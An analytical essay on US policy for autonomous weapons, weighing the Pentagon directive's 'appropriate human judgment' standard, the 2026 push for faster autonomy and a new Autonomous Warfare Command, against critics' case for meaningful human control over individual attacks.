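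On his account, the directive bans no type of autonomous weapon. A weapon that troops could not use lawfully would fail its legal review, but the same is true of rifles and bombs. He describes senior review as a simple checklist of requirements that any weapon should be able to meet. The US delegation had taken a similar position in Geneva years earlier. Meier (2016), in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, told other governments that the directive "neither encourages nor prohibits" the development of lethal autonomous weapons.

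Horowitz also says the directive has never required a human in the loop. The phrase does not appear in it, and he says the omission was intentional. He would prefer to drop terms like "in the loop" for autonomous weapons, because they suggest continuous supervision of each weapon, which many ordinary guided missiles don't have. He makes an exception for nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them.

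Pentagon officials have added to the confusion. In June 2026, when Bloomberg asked about the new targeting doctrine, one replied that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", NDTV reported. The directive doesn't require this. It may be current practice, but a government can change a practice without changing the directive. Horowitz wants officials to say instead that a human is always responsible for the use of force.

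### The case for judgement before launch

Meier told the 2016 meeting that the relationship between people and machines extends through a weapon's development and use and "is not limited to the moment of a decision to engage a target". On this view, people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" without approving each strike. Engineers and officials exercise judgement when they decide what the weapon should be able to attack, testers when they decide whether it is reliable enough, and commanders when they decide whether to use it, where and for how long. People have therefore made many of the decisions that determine the target before the weapon selects it.

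The United States developed this argument in its 2018 paper by separating judgement from control. An operator may control every function of a weapon and still exercise "little, if any, judgment" if she presses a button by reflex whenever the machine recommends a strike. Automation can also improve judgement by taking over basic tasks and giving her time to understand the wider situation. The paper gives the example of a US Air Force system that takes control of an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns it to the pilot once the danger has passed. The pilot loses control for a few seconds, but the aircraft does what he would have wanted.

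In the button example, the US government concedes its critics' point that a person's approval can be worthless. The government's remedy is better design, training and planning, while many critics also want stronger requirements for control.

Horowitz illustrates his position with weapons that are progressively harder to justify. A commander authorises the use of Phalanx to protect the ship, and an operator decides when to switch it to automatic. Horowitz then imagines a pilot launching an air-to-air missile with AI targeting where communications have failed. The missile turns on its seeker, finds an enemy aircraft and destroys it, and nobody can call it back. Horowitz sees the same human decisions here as with the radar-guided missiles pilots use now, and says the difference is that the seeker is smarter.

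This argument is persuasive if the pilot has chosen the aircraft the missile will hit. If the missile chooses among whatever aircraft it finds, the difference is more than a smarter seeker, because the Pentagon itself would classify the missile as autonomous rather than semi-autonomous. The commander would still have made a decision, but only to attack aircraft of a certain kind in a certain area.

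Horowitz openly accepts this in his next example, in which an uncrewed combat aircraft enters an active war zone with orders to attack enemy bombers, finds some and fires. He argues that the commander who sent it has exercised judgement and is accountable for the result. The United States' *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) also list, among uses of autonomy, selecting and engaging specific targets that the commander or operator "did not know of" when activating the weapon.

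Horowitz is more cautious about an autonomous tank, because ground combat involves so many different situations and targets. He expects such a tank to need a large degree of human oversight and a narrower mission unless AI improves substantially. He also thinks it is much easier to show that a weapon can recognise ships and aircraft than to show that it can judge whether a particular person is a combatant. His rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to imagine autonomous weapons working well without weakening human accountability.

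The legal argument starts from a principle both sides accept, that the law of war binds people, not weapons. The United States concludes that the commander must judge whether an attack is lawful, so the machine need not be able to. Its 2018 paper describes two ways to use a fairly simple weapon lawfully. A commander could confine it to an area that is itself a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex, much as she might shell that area with artillery. Or its makers could program it to respond only to a signal that civilian objects generally don't emit, such as an enemy radar's transmissions. In both cases she can judge the attack in advance because the limits exclude most of the risks she would have to consider.

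Both examples are sound, but they are easy cases, and the swarm in the valley is not much like either. The valley as a whole is not a military objective, and the shape of an armoured vehicle is less conclusive than a radar signal, since an army may use the same vehicle as an ambulance. Judgement before launch could still be enough if the commander has recent information, the search is short and the drones have proved reliable at telling vehicles apart. It becomes harder to defend as the search gets longer, the area larger or the population denser. The US argument therefore shows that judgement before launch can be enough, but not that it always is, and the directive leaves officials and commanders to decide when it is.

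### Why defenders oppose a fixed rule

The policy's defenders regard that discretion as its main strength. The United States calls "appropriate" a flexible term and argues that the right level of human judgement can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within a weapon.

If a fixed rule required a person to approve every shot, a ship's crew could lose the automatic mode that protects them when many missiles arrive at once. A rule loose enough to preserve that mode, requiring only that a person switch the weapon on and watch, would be far too weak for a machine fighting in a city, where a supervisor might have only a moment to distinguish a fighter from a resident. A compromise between the two would still be too strict for the ship and too lax for the city.

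This argument is strong against a single rule for all weapons but weaker against several rules. A government could require approval of each strike in cities and allow automatic fire at missiles over the sea. The directive already treats defence differently from attack, and equipment differently from people. But the Pentagon uses these distinctions to decide who must review a weapon, not how much human involvement each kind of weapon must have.

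The United States also objects that technology changes quickly enough to make detailed international standards obsolete. A weapon that would be indiscriminate if built today might, with better sensors, put civilians at less risk than the alternatives. In another paper for the Geneva talks, the United States (2019) argued that autonomy could reduce civilian casualties, help investigators examine possible legal violations, and automatically record where unexploded ordnance lies. These are reasons to avoid banning a technology too early, but they concern what future weapons could do and do not establish that any particular weapon protects civilians better.

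In 2018 the United States responded to the worry that nobody would be responsible for an autonomous weapon's mistakes by saying that machines "are not intervening moral agents". A commander remains responsible for using force even when her weapon selects the target. This rule assigns responsibility clearly, but it doesn't settle whether she knew enough to make the decision well. A commander who sends an autonomous swarm into a valley is responsible for what it attacks, yet the directive sets no minimum for what she must know about the valley before she launches the swarm.

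## The case for faster and wider autonomy

Horowitz defends the directive largely as it stands. Donald Trump's defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and the officials around him want the armed forces to adopt autonomous weapons faster and for more purposes. Their allies in the arms industry include Palmer Luckey, whose company Anduril sells drones. He argues that an AI arsenal could prevent a third world war (Steckler, 2026, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*).

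Advocates of faster and wider autonomy base their case on four claims about modern war: enemies jam the link between a drone and its operator, missiles and drones arrive faster than people can react, one person will have to direct many cheap machines, and rivals will build autonomous weapons whatever the United States does. Much of this is true, but the best evidence often supports a more limited kind of autonomy than the advocates want.

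### Jamming

Jamming, one of the main defences against drones in Ukraine, can block the GPS signal a drone uses to find its position or cut the radio link to its pilot. A drone that navigated without GPS and made its decisions on board would need neither. Steckler, who has served as a US Army aviation officer and interviewed people with experience of the war, accepts this reasoning but finds that the vast majority of drones in Ukraine are far from autonomous.

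Most are first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Some crews have replaced the radio link with a fibre-optic cable, which leaves the pilot in full control. Others use terminal guidance. The pilot picks a target, and software keeps the drone heading for it if the link fails. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, supplies guidance modules at $300 a drone. Steckler cites a March 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from roughly 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, though the strikes remained imprecise.

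This is good evidence that onboard software helps against jamming. But a drone with terminal guidance counts as only semi-autonomous under US policy, so the military can already buy it without senior approval.

The case for letting a drone choose its own target is strongest on longer flights. A cable limits the drone's range, and terminal guidance only helps if the pilot finds the target before the link fails. If the enemy jams the whole approach, a drone that can't select a target may be useless against moving targets. Air Force planners had this problem in mind in 2009, when they described autonomous strikes as an alternative to a dependable datalink.

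Such a drone is much less certain to choose its targets well. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models small enough to run on a drone perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. They also have to cope with smoke, plywood decoys and cloaks that hide a soldier's body heat. US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes. Telling a working tank from a wreck, or a fighter from a civilian, is harder still, and an operator cannot help if the drone's communications are jammed.

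### Speed

The claim that people react too slowly is well supported in missile defence. The Navy has relied on Phalanx's automatic mode since 1980 for this reason. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, extended the argument to space at a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, Senator Joni Ernst asked him whether the rules were keeping up with the department's spending on autonomous weapons. He replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating".

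One of his examples was Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield. He hoped that an interceptor in orbit could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before it released decoys. Few people could make a considered decision in that time, but the directive already allows a weapon that has passed senior review to fire without anyone approving the shot. The example shows why some weapons need autonomy, but it doesn't identify any part of the directive that prevents it.

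Michael also made a better argument for a revision, that policy should reflect the different levels of risk autonomous systems carry. He mentioned drones that would search for mines in the Strait of Hormuz, a lesson of the war with Iran. A drone that mistakes a rock for a mine wastes an explosive charge, but an interceptor that mistakes a satellite launch for an attack could start a war.

Commanders planning an attack often have more time than a ship's crew facing a missile, and software has already made preparing a strike much faster. Maven Smart System, a decision-support system from the US company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran. Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, as saying that image recognition had raised the number of targets staff could process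 in a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000. Adding Claude, a large language model from the US company Anthropic, raised it to 5,000.

The strikes averaged about 340 a day. The figures may count different things, but they suggest that staff could process targets much faster than the military was hitting them. If so, weapons that chose their own targets might not have sped up the campaign much. Steckler adds that the faster targeting has not brought strategic success.

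When Hegseth talks about speed, he often means the speed of procurement. In a September 2026 speech covered by Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), he complained that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." Letting weapons select their own targets does not make procurement faster.

The directive could slow procurement in one respect, though, because a weapon whose algorithms change substantially must go through both senior reviews again. That is reasonable for a missile whose makers update it every few years, but it could delay a drone whose engineers rewrite its recognition software every month to keep up with enemy decoys. Advocates are right to complain about this, but a quicker review of updates could solve the problem without giving up the review of the original weapon.

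### Mass

Hegseth wants both expensive, sophisticated weapons and large numbers of cheap drones. Ukraine turned to cheap drones because it was short of armour and aircraft. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) cites an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties.

If every drone needs its own crew, the number of trained people limits how many can fly. The Air Force planned for about 27 pilots for each Predator or Reaper patrol, and no military could operate thousands of drones at that ratio. Advocates therefore want one person to direct many machines. In *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) reported for the Associated Press that experts expected faster data processing and communication between machines to push people into supervisory roles, especially if militaries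 used swarms.

The war in Ukraine is stronger evidence for the value of large numbers of uncrewed systems than for the need for autonomy. Russia and Ukraine make millions of these systems a year, and most depend on a pilot's skill. Steckler describes swarming as immature. Swarms are vulnerable to electronic warfare in their own ways, and at least one pilot still controls them. In January 2026 the chief executive of The Fourth Law, which has a commercial interest in autonomy, called the state of swarming "overstated".

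An army with plenty of pilots can use large numbers of drones without much autonomy. One with few pilots, or one that wants hundreds of drones to attack together, has more reason to want swarms. But the more immediate problem for the United States is making the drones. Steckler finds that large-scale production would need a huge expansion of manufacturing and alternatives to Chinese components, and those alternatives don't yet exist.

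### Rivals

Trump made the argument from rivalry in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI and national security. He wrote that competitors had continued to deploy AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", while earlier US administrations slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy". He named no competitor or weapon in the memorandum to support this.

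It is reasonable to assume that China and Russia will develop military AI, but the claim that the United States would lose by keeping its safeguards needs more evidence. Michael told the Senate that the United States was six to twelve months ahead of China in AI, but he was talking about the underlying technology rather than autonomous weapons. A lead in language models is weak evidence of whose drones would work better in battlefield conditions such as smoke.

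Rivals also give the Pentagon a reason to be cautious about autonomy. Steckler writes that China is reportedly training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms. An enemy gains more from learning to deceive a weapon when that weapon makes more decisions by itself.

Advocates' best reply is that waiting is also risky. A large war would give the Pentagon the money and political will to adopt autonomous drones, but Steckler warns that by then it might be too late. The military would also have to redesign its training, supply and doctrine, so he wants it to start now. He counts testing and oversight among the eight barriers to adoption, but would modernise rather than remove them, because troops won't rely on weapons they don't trust.

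### From Replicator to "AI-first"

These arguments were shaping US policy before Trump returned to office. In August 2023, seven months after she signed the revised directive, Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of expendable autonomous vehicles within 24 months. The aim was to keep pace with China by shifting US forces towards systems that were "small, smart, cheap, and many".

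Three months later, Bajak found the details vague and the funding uncertain. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell him whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. Reliable public figures for what Replicator delivered are hard to find, and its target of thousands does not show that thousands reached the troops. Many of the planned vehicles could also move autonomously without choosing whom to attack.

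In 2025 the Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops, tests and fields large numbers of drones. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Signals New Autonomous Warfare Sub-Unified Command* describes the group as essentially Replicator's successor.

Hegseth widened the scope of the Pentagon's AI effort. On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing for contractors. One of them, an AI strategy, called for an "'AI-first' warfighting force across all components". Hegseth wanted the armed forces to reinvent how they work rather than add AI to existing routines.

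The strategy set up seven "pace-setting projects", each with one accountable leader and what the Department of War called "aggressive timelines". Two of the projects directly concern how the military chooses and attacks targets. In Swarm Forge, elite combat units and technology companies compete to find new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) for battle management and decision support.

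Agent Network could change human judgement without involving an autonomous weapon. An agent might find a target, compare the available weapons and draft a strike plan, leaving an officer to approve the plan and a semi-autonomous missile to carry it out. The directive covers the missile but not software outside a weapon system.

### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The joint targeting doctrine of April 2026 is unclassified but unpublished, so the public knows it mainly through a June Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. In a new chapter on the future of targeting, the doctrine forecasts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that speed and rivalry together "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

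The passages that Bloomberg quotes don't define "actions". An AI system could initiate a second look at a suspicious truck or an attack on it. The second look would be routine automation, while the attack would put a human on the loop for the use of force. The phrase "completely autonomous systems" seems to refer to more than sensors, but "may require" is a forecast. Doctrine guides how staff plan and conduct strikes, but a weapon that selected its own targets would still have to meet the directive.

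Human monitoring also conflicts with the argument from jamming. A person can supervise a distant weapon only over a working link, and the advocates' first reason for autonomy is that the link will fail. When the link fails, a system designed for a human on the loop will operate with the human out of the loop, unless its designers design it to stop operating.

The doctrine itself warns that relying exclusively on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and that this calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", which the document doesn't supply. It tells the military to avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. An appendix on the history of automation in targeting adds that automation can't replace human thinking, and that commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use.

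The document also has new material on reducing civilian harm. It came out weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Bloomberg could not establish whether the doctrine drew on that war. Several targeting experts hoped that more AI could prevent such mistakes, for example by checking a proposed target against public maps and alerting a person to anything odd. This is a good argument for using AI in targeting, but the AI would only add a check before a decision that a person would still make.

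The Pentagon official who told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions also said that the department's AI "technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". That statement and the disputed chapter could both be accurate, because the chapter is about the future. Even for the present, the statement must exclude some automated weapons, because Phalanx selects and fires at targets in its automatic mode.

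A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision came out of a "multi-year process". If so, the work began before Hegseth took office, and he isn't the only one interested in machines that initiate actions.

### Memorandum 11

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026, less than three weeks after Michael's testimony. It ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then to review it every year rather than every ten.

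The memorandum required the update to promote the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and to fit a wider policy of "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It doesn't mention "appropriate levels of human judgment" or senior review, so it left the Pentagon to decide whether senior review counts as an unnecessary barrier.

The same policy calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon could meet that definition if a person monitored it but never approved a strike, and the definition doesn't specify that a person must do the monitoring.

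The memorandum refers throughout to the chain of command, the line of officials and officers who hold lawful authority, from the president down. It says commanders stay responsible at every level, and it also uses the chain of command to restrict companies that supply AI, an issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A clear chain of command establishes who may order an attack and who answers for it, but it takes a standard of human judgement to establish how much that person must know about the target.

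The memorandum also repealed National Security Memorandum 25, which the Biden administration issued in 2024 to govern AI across the national security agencies. According to Toh's *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (2025), the 2024 memorandum listed risks that agencies should reduce and required cost-benefit assessments, independent review, training and channels for whistleblowers. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House called the 2024 memorandum outdated and complained of "ideological mandates" and dependence on single suppliers.

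The repeal removed a layer of checks around the Pentagon's directive but left the directive in place. Those checks were weaker than they looked because, as Toh points out, agencies had sweeping discretion to waive them. Trump ordered a replacement policy within 90 days, with a classified annex, so outsiders may not see all of the new rules.

A week after Trump signed, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried update. Weaker safeguards, he warned, could lead to attacks on US or allied troops and on civilians in countries that host US forces. He suggested that an enemy might trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident, in the hope that the host government would close its bases to the United States. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

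Gallego starts from the same rivalry as the memorandum but concludes that one bad accident could harm the United States more than a few months' delay in fielding a drone. Gallego's reason is that the country fights far from home and depends on other countries' bases and airspace.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth proposed the largest organisational change, an Autonomous Warfare Command, in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, on 30 September 2026. It would be led by an officer of four-star rank, the highest in the peacetime US military. It would join the 11 existing combatant commands, which run US operations in a region or a field such as space. The newest dates from 2019.

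Most combatant commands direct forces that the Army, Navy and other services train and equip. The new Autonomous Warfare Command would also have "service-like authorities" to buy equipment and spread autonomous systems across the armed forces. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth drew a lesson from Ukraine about adaptation rather than any one type of drone. He wanted soldiers, engineers and companies to work together and change their machines quickly.

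An interim team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. Owen West, who took leave from his post as head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, runs the project with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. Their teams will use realistic exercises, and combat when possible, to decide which systems to expand. Combat reveals faults that no test range can, but it can't replace the realistic testing that the directive expects before a weapon is fielded.

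West and Strasiser set the project's deadlines on 30 November in a one-page memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). They planned to discuss the command's powers with Congress by 31 December, send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and reach an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. They wrote that if Congress doesn't pass the necessary law, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Delegation might produce a working headquarters, but with less independence than Hegseth described.

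The idea has some support in Congress. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed giving the Pentagon the option of creating a similar command, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. The committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, wanted the command to standardise how the services use uncrewed systems in combat. But by December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* was reporting doubts about whether the annual defence policy bill would support it, citing signals from the head of the House Armed Services Committee.

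Funding is also uncertain. The Pentagon asked to raise the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group's budget from $225.9 million in fiscal year 2026 to more than $54 billion in 2027, about 240 times as much, and Hegseth said the group would help launch the command. According to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026), nearly all of the increase depends on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by simple majority. Myers (2026) reported in October, in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*, that the bill's passage was in doubt, and Defense Daily has since described reconciliation as apparently at a dead end.

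Several specialists accept that the military needs more drones but doubt that it needs this command. Mark Cancian of CSIS would prefer an agency that develops systems and hands them to the services, as the Missile Defense Agency does. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth’s Big Project* quotes him calling it "a very bad idea" for a distant headquarters to take over the services' drone operations, which need close coordination with the troops they support. In Common Dreams' *Have You Even Heard of RASCOM?*, an opinion article on the Senate proposal, Justin Logan of the Cato Institute predicts that such a command would act as "a sales team" for robotics.

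Logan's worry applies to human judgement as well as budgets. Officers whose command exists to spread autonomous systems would have a professional interest in finding uses for them. The directive gives the decision on certain autonomous weapons to three officials outside the programme, and that separation will matter more if a four-star general backs the programme.

### What exists so far

Announced plans for autonomous warfare go well beyond the existing equipment. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* lists programmes under way in the services, including uncrewed boats that watch shipping in the Middle East and semi-autonomous aircraft designed to fly beside crewed fighters. The table compares these programmes with the larger plans as of early December 2026.

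| Status | Examples |
|---|---|
| In use | Phalanx's automatic mode; Maven for targeting; uncrewed boats for surveillance |
| Funded | $225.9 million for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in fiscal year 2026 |
| In development | Semi-autonomous aircraft to accompany crewed fighters; an uncrewed Navy tanker |
| Requested | More than $54 billion for the group in fiscal year 2027 |
| Planned | The Autonomous Warfare Command, by 1 October 2027 |
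| Suggested as a future possibility | AI that initiates actions under human monitoring; "completely autonomous systems" |

The systems in use show little about how the United States would employ a weapon that finds its own targets. Phalanx defends a ship against objects, Maven recommends targets to people, and the boats carry out surveillance. The $54 billion request does not show how much would go to such weapons either, because "autonomous" in a budget can describe a drone that flies itself to an area but attacks only what a person chooses.

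## The case that the US standard does not secure human control

Campaigners, the ICRC and many governments object that US policy lets a person launch an attack without knowing enough about it or being able to stop it. Many of them want states to adopt "meaningful human control" instead. Hegseth and his allies, by contrast, complain that the policy slows autonomous weapons down.

### What meaningful human control requires

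Article 36, a British campaign group, coined the phrase in April 2013 in an argument with its own government. A minister had just promised parliament that the operation of weapons "will always be under human control". But the Ministry of Defence had written in 2011 that it would be "only a small technical step" for a drone to fire based on its own sensors, and that this would be legal if the system properly assessed the principles of the law of war. Article 36 replied in *Killer Robots* (2013) that somebody always sets a weapon's parameters, so a promise of human control means little until the government explains how much control it means.

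The group wanted meaningful human control "over individual attacks". The people planning an attack would need to know about the target area, what the weapon would do there, and why a particular target had been suggested. A human would have to start the attack by a deliberate act, and those who decided to attack would have to answer for the outcome.

Article 36 (2016) later added that the weapon must be predictable, reliable and clear enough for its users to understand. It also explained that people and vehicles come and go, so a commander's knowledge of an area goes out of date. In equally complex surroundings, a larger area or a longer search therefore means less control. Someone may need to be able to stop a weapon that operates for a long time.

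This argument does not require a person to approve every shot. Article 36 accepts that one attack can include several objects, but it opposes letting a weapon move from one attack to the next without anyone considering the new target and its surroundings.

Article 36's memo *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) described a person who presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on, and the United States used almost the same example five years later. Both concluded that pressing the button isn't enough. But the US clause governs a weapon's design, while meaningful human control applies to each attack and depends on whether the people responsible know enough about the attack and can act on what they know.

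### One strike under both standards

In the earlier example, a swarm of fifty drones searches a valley for two hours and attacks any armoured vehicle it finds. Suppose that scouts saw a dozen enemy vehicles there that morning, and that a road runs through the valley to a village.

Once senior officials have approved the swarm under the directive, the commander must judge that the attack is lawful and set its area and duration. The directive doesn't specify how recent the scouts' report must be or whether she needs live video of the road, and it doesn't clearly require that anyone be able to recall the drones.

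Article 36 discussed a similar case in 2016 and thought that a weapon might reasonably strike the individual vehicles in a group if they were in a bounded area the commander knew about. As the group spreads out, the commander understands less about what is around each vehicle, until she can no longer reasonably assess whether the whole attack is legal.

The strike probably passes both tests if the dozen vehicles are parked in one field, the commander has just seen video of that field, and the drones search for ten minutes. If she selects that particular formation, the drones also count as semi-autonomous in US usage. The two-hour search of the whole valley could pass the US test, but it would probably fail Article 36's, because she would need to think separately about strikes an hour and several kilometres apart. Control stops being meaningful somewhere between these two cases, and Article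 36 admits that its list of requirements doesn't settle where.

### A standard with no minimum

Human Rights Watch, which reviewed the 2023 directive with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, objects that neither it nor the earlier version makes clear what an "appropriate level" of judgement is or who decides.

A standard restrains officials only if they can breach it. One official could insist on live video of the target area before launch, while another accepted a map and yesterday's report, and both could claim to be applying the directive. Practice could also change without any change to the wording. The targeting doctrine that NDTV described shifts humans from initiating actions to monitoring them, and officials could call either role "appropriate". The directive's other rules impose limits, but none specifies what counts as "appropriate".

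Defenders of the US standard reply that "meaningful human control" is undefined too. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that people were using the phrase without specifying whether they meant control over a weapon, its critical functions or each attack. Article 36 concedes that the phrase is vague. It wrote that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would raise the same question as "meaningful", and that it had always offered the phrase as a way to structure debate.

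So the reply succeeds if the choice is only between two adjectives, but the idea behind the phrase is reasonably clear. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control*, Horowitz and Scharre, who both worked on the US policy, concluded that the core of the idea is informed action. Critics have also attached firmer rules to the phrase, and the reply has little force against such proposals. Human Rights Watch wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and an inspector could apply that rule without knowing what "meaningful" means. In 2024 the ICRC argued that the principle of human control should guide a treaty even if the text never lists "human control" as a requirement.

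### The Pentagon as its own judge

The Pentagon seeks the weapons, writes the standard, decides whether a weapon needs senior review and conducts the review. It can also waive the review, and it does not release the results. Even officials acting in good faith could gradually accept less human judgement, and people outside the department may have no way to notice.

Human Rights Watch found several clauses that add to this discretion. A Pentagon official answered some of its objections at a briefing in January 2023.

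| Clause | Human Rights Watch's objection | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Will" replaces "shall" | "Shall" indicates a legal obligation | The department's style guide rules out "shall" |
| New definition of "unintended engagement" | It may leave out indirect harm from a strike on the intended target | The official said the aim was to broaden the term |
| "Control" disappears from a passage on failures | "Control" covers both the judgement and the physical act of stopping a weapon | The official said the word raised questions about how it differed from "judgment" |
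| Waivers | Officials can skip senior review in urgent cases | Testing and legal duties still apply |
| Foreign sales | The United States loses exclusive control of what it sells | Sales need approval under existing export rules |
| Weapons that target people | The directive allows them with senior review, or without it under a waiver | The directive bans no type of weapon |

The objection to "will" is weak, because the style guide does contain that rule. The objection about unintended engagements is also weak, because the new definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage. The deleted reference to control concerned "unauthorized parties" who might take over a weapon. That is a different problem from a commander who knows too little, and reviewers must still check for tampering. The official's explanation is more revealing than the deletion, because it confirms that the Pentagon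 prefers to talk about judgement alone.

The objections to waivers and to weapons that target people are stronger. Human Rights Watch welcomed the new geographic limits and accepted that the exemption for local defence against missiles may be legitimate. But it pointed out that the directive distinguishes people from equipment mainly by relaxing the rules for equipment. It also wanted a law or policy for the whole government, because the directive does not cover the police or border forces.

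The Pentagon's best reply is that the officials who approve a weapon are outside the programme that builds it, and that publishing how a drone recognises a tank would help the enemy disguise one. Both points are true, but the second justifies secrecy about a weapon's design, not about how many weapons have been reviewed or received waivers. A treaty would solve only part of the problem, because governments would probably still review most of their own weapons, but outsiders could hold them to a fixed set of prohibitions.

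### The link between the decision and the death

Article 36 explains the argument from predictability with an existing weapon, the sensor-fused shell. Troops fire it over an area that a commander has chosen. Its sensors search for something like the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and it strikes the first match. Because the commander doesn't choose the vehicle, the shell could strike a tractor, lorry or school bus with a warm engine.

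An operator's decision leads to the intended death only if she can foresee what the sensors will accept as a target, what else is in the area, and what may change before the strike. She often can when the area is small and the weapon flies for only a few seconds. During a long search, a bus may arrive that wasn't there when she decided to launch. If the weapon hits the bus, she caused the passengers' deaths in the sense that she launched the weapon, but she did not consider them in her decision.

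The problem is worse if a weapon keeps learning after someone activates it, because even its engineers may not know what it will accept as a target. The ICRC argues that such a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature and therefore already illegal. It calls these weapons "unpredictable" because people can't adequately understand, predict or explain their workings and effects. It doesn't apply the term to every weapon that chooses among targets.

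Article 36 adds a legal argument. The law of war requires people to check the target, weigh the harm to civilians and cancel if necessary for each attack, but nobody has fixed how large an attack can be. If a commander can treat two hours of strikes across a valley as a single attack, she can weigh the total expected harm against the total military gain. A strike on a single vehicle beside a school might be unlawful by itself but judged lawful as part of that total. Autonomous weapons make it tempting to define "attack" this broadly, and a national legal review offers little protection if the reviewers do the same.

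This seems to me the most important of Article 36's arguments, because it would hold even if the drones worked exactly as designed.

Defenders of the US standard can reply that ordinary weapons are uncertain too. A gunner can't know who will walk into a field while the shell is in the air. Article 36 agrees that no weapon is completely predictable, so the disagreement is about degree. This reply helps the Pentagon in the field example but not much in the valley one. Governments evidently think the wording matters. Glavcom, a Ukrainian news site relaying the *Washington Post*, reported that US and Russian delegates got requirements for predictable and reliable AI removed from a draft in Geneva in September 2026.

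Defenders also argue that precise machines may spare civilians. Ramos (2026) defends human judgement in *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay that opens during a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, but acknowledges in the title how badly that judgement can fail. A drone that could reliably tell an ambulance from a troop carrier might do better than a tired gunner.

ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) answers that the most technologically sophisticated wars of recent years have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation", not better outcomes for civilians. This shows that advanced weapons don't guarantee restraint. It doesn't show that the weapons caused the devastation, because an army with accurate bombs can still choose bad targets or drop too many. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* reports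 that in July 2026 a Russian drone of a type able to choose its own targets hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. It doesn't establish whether the drone or an operator chose the petrol station, and one incident can't show how often such drones make mistakes.

The precision argument therefore rebuts the claim that autonomous weapons must always kill more civilians. But it doesn't justify unpredictable weapons, because testers can't show that a weapon is precise if they can't predict how it will behave. It also doesn't solve the problem of the commander in the valley, who can't learn from a good average record whether a school bus is on the road today.

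### Who answers for a mistake

If the swarm destroys the bus, possibly nobody has committed a crime, even though the children died because of decisions made by the commander, the programmers and the officials who approved the drones. War crimes generally require a guilty state of mind, and a court can't punish a drone. The commander followed the approved procedure and had no reason to expect a bus. The programmers were thousands of miles away and never intended to destroy it. The officials relied on honest test results.

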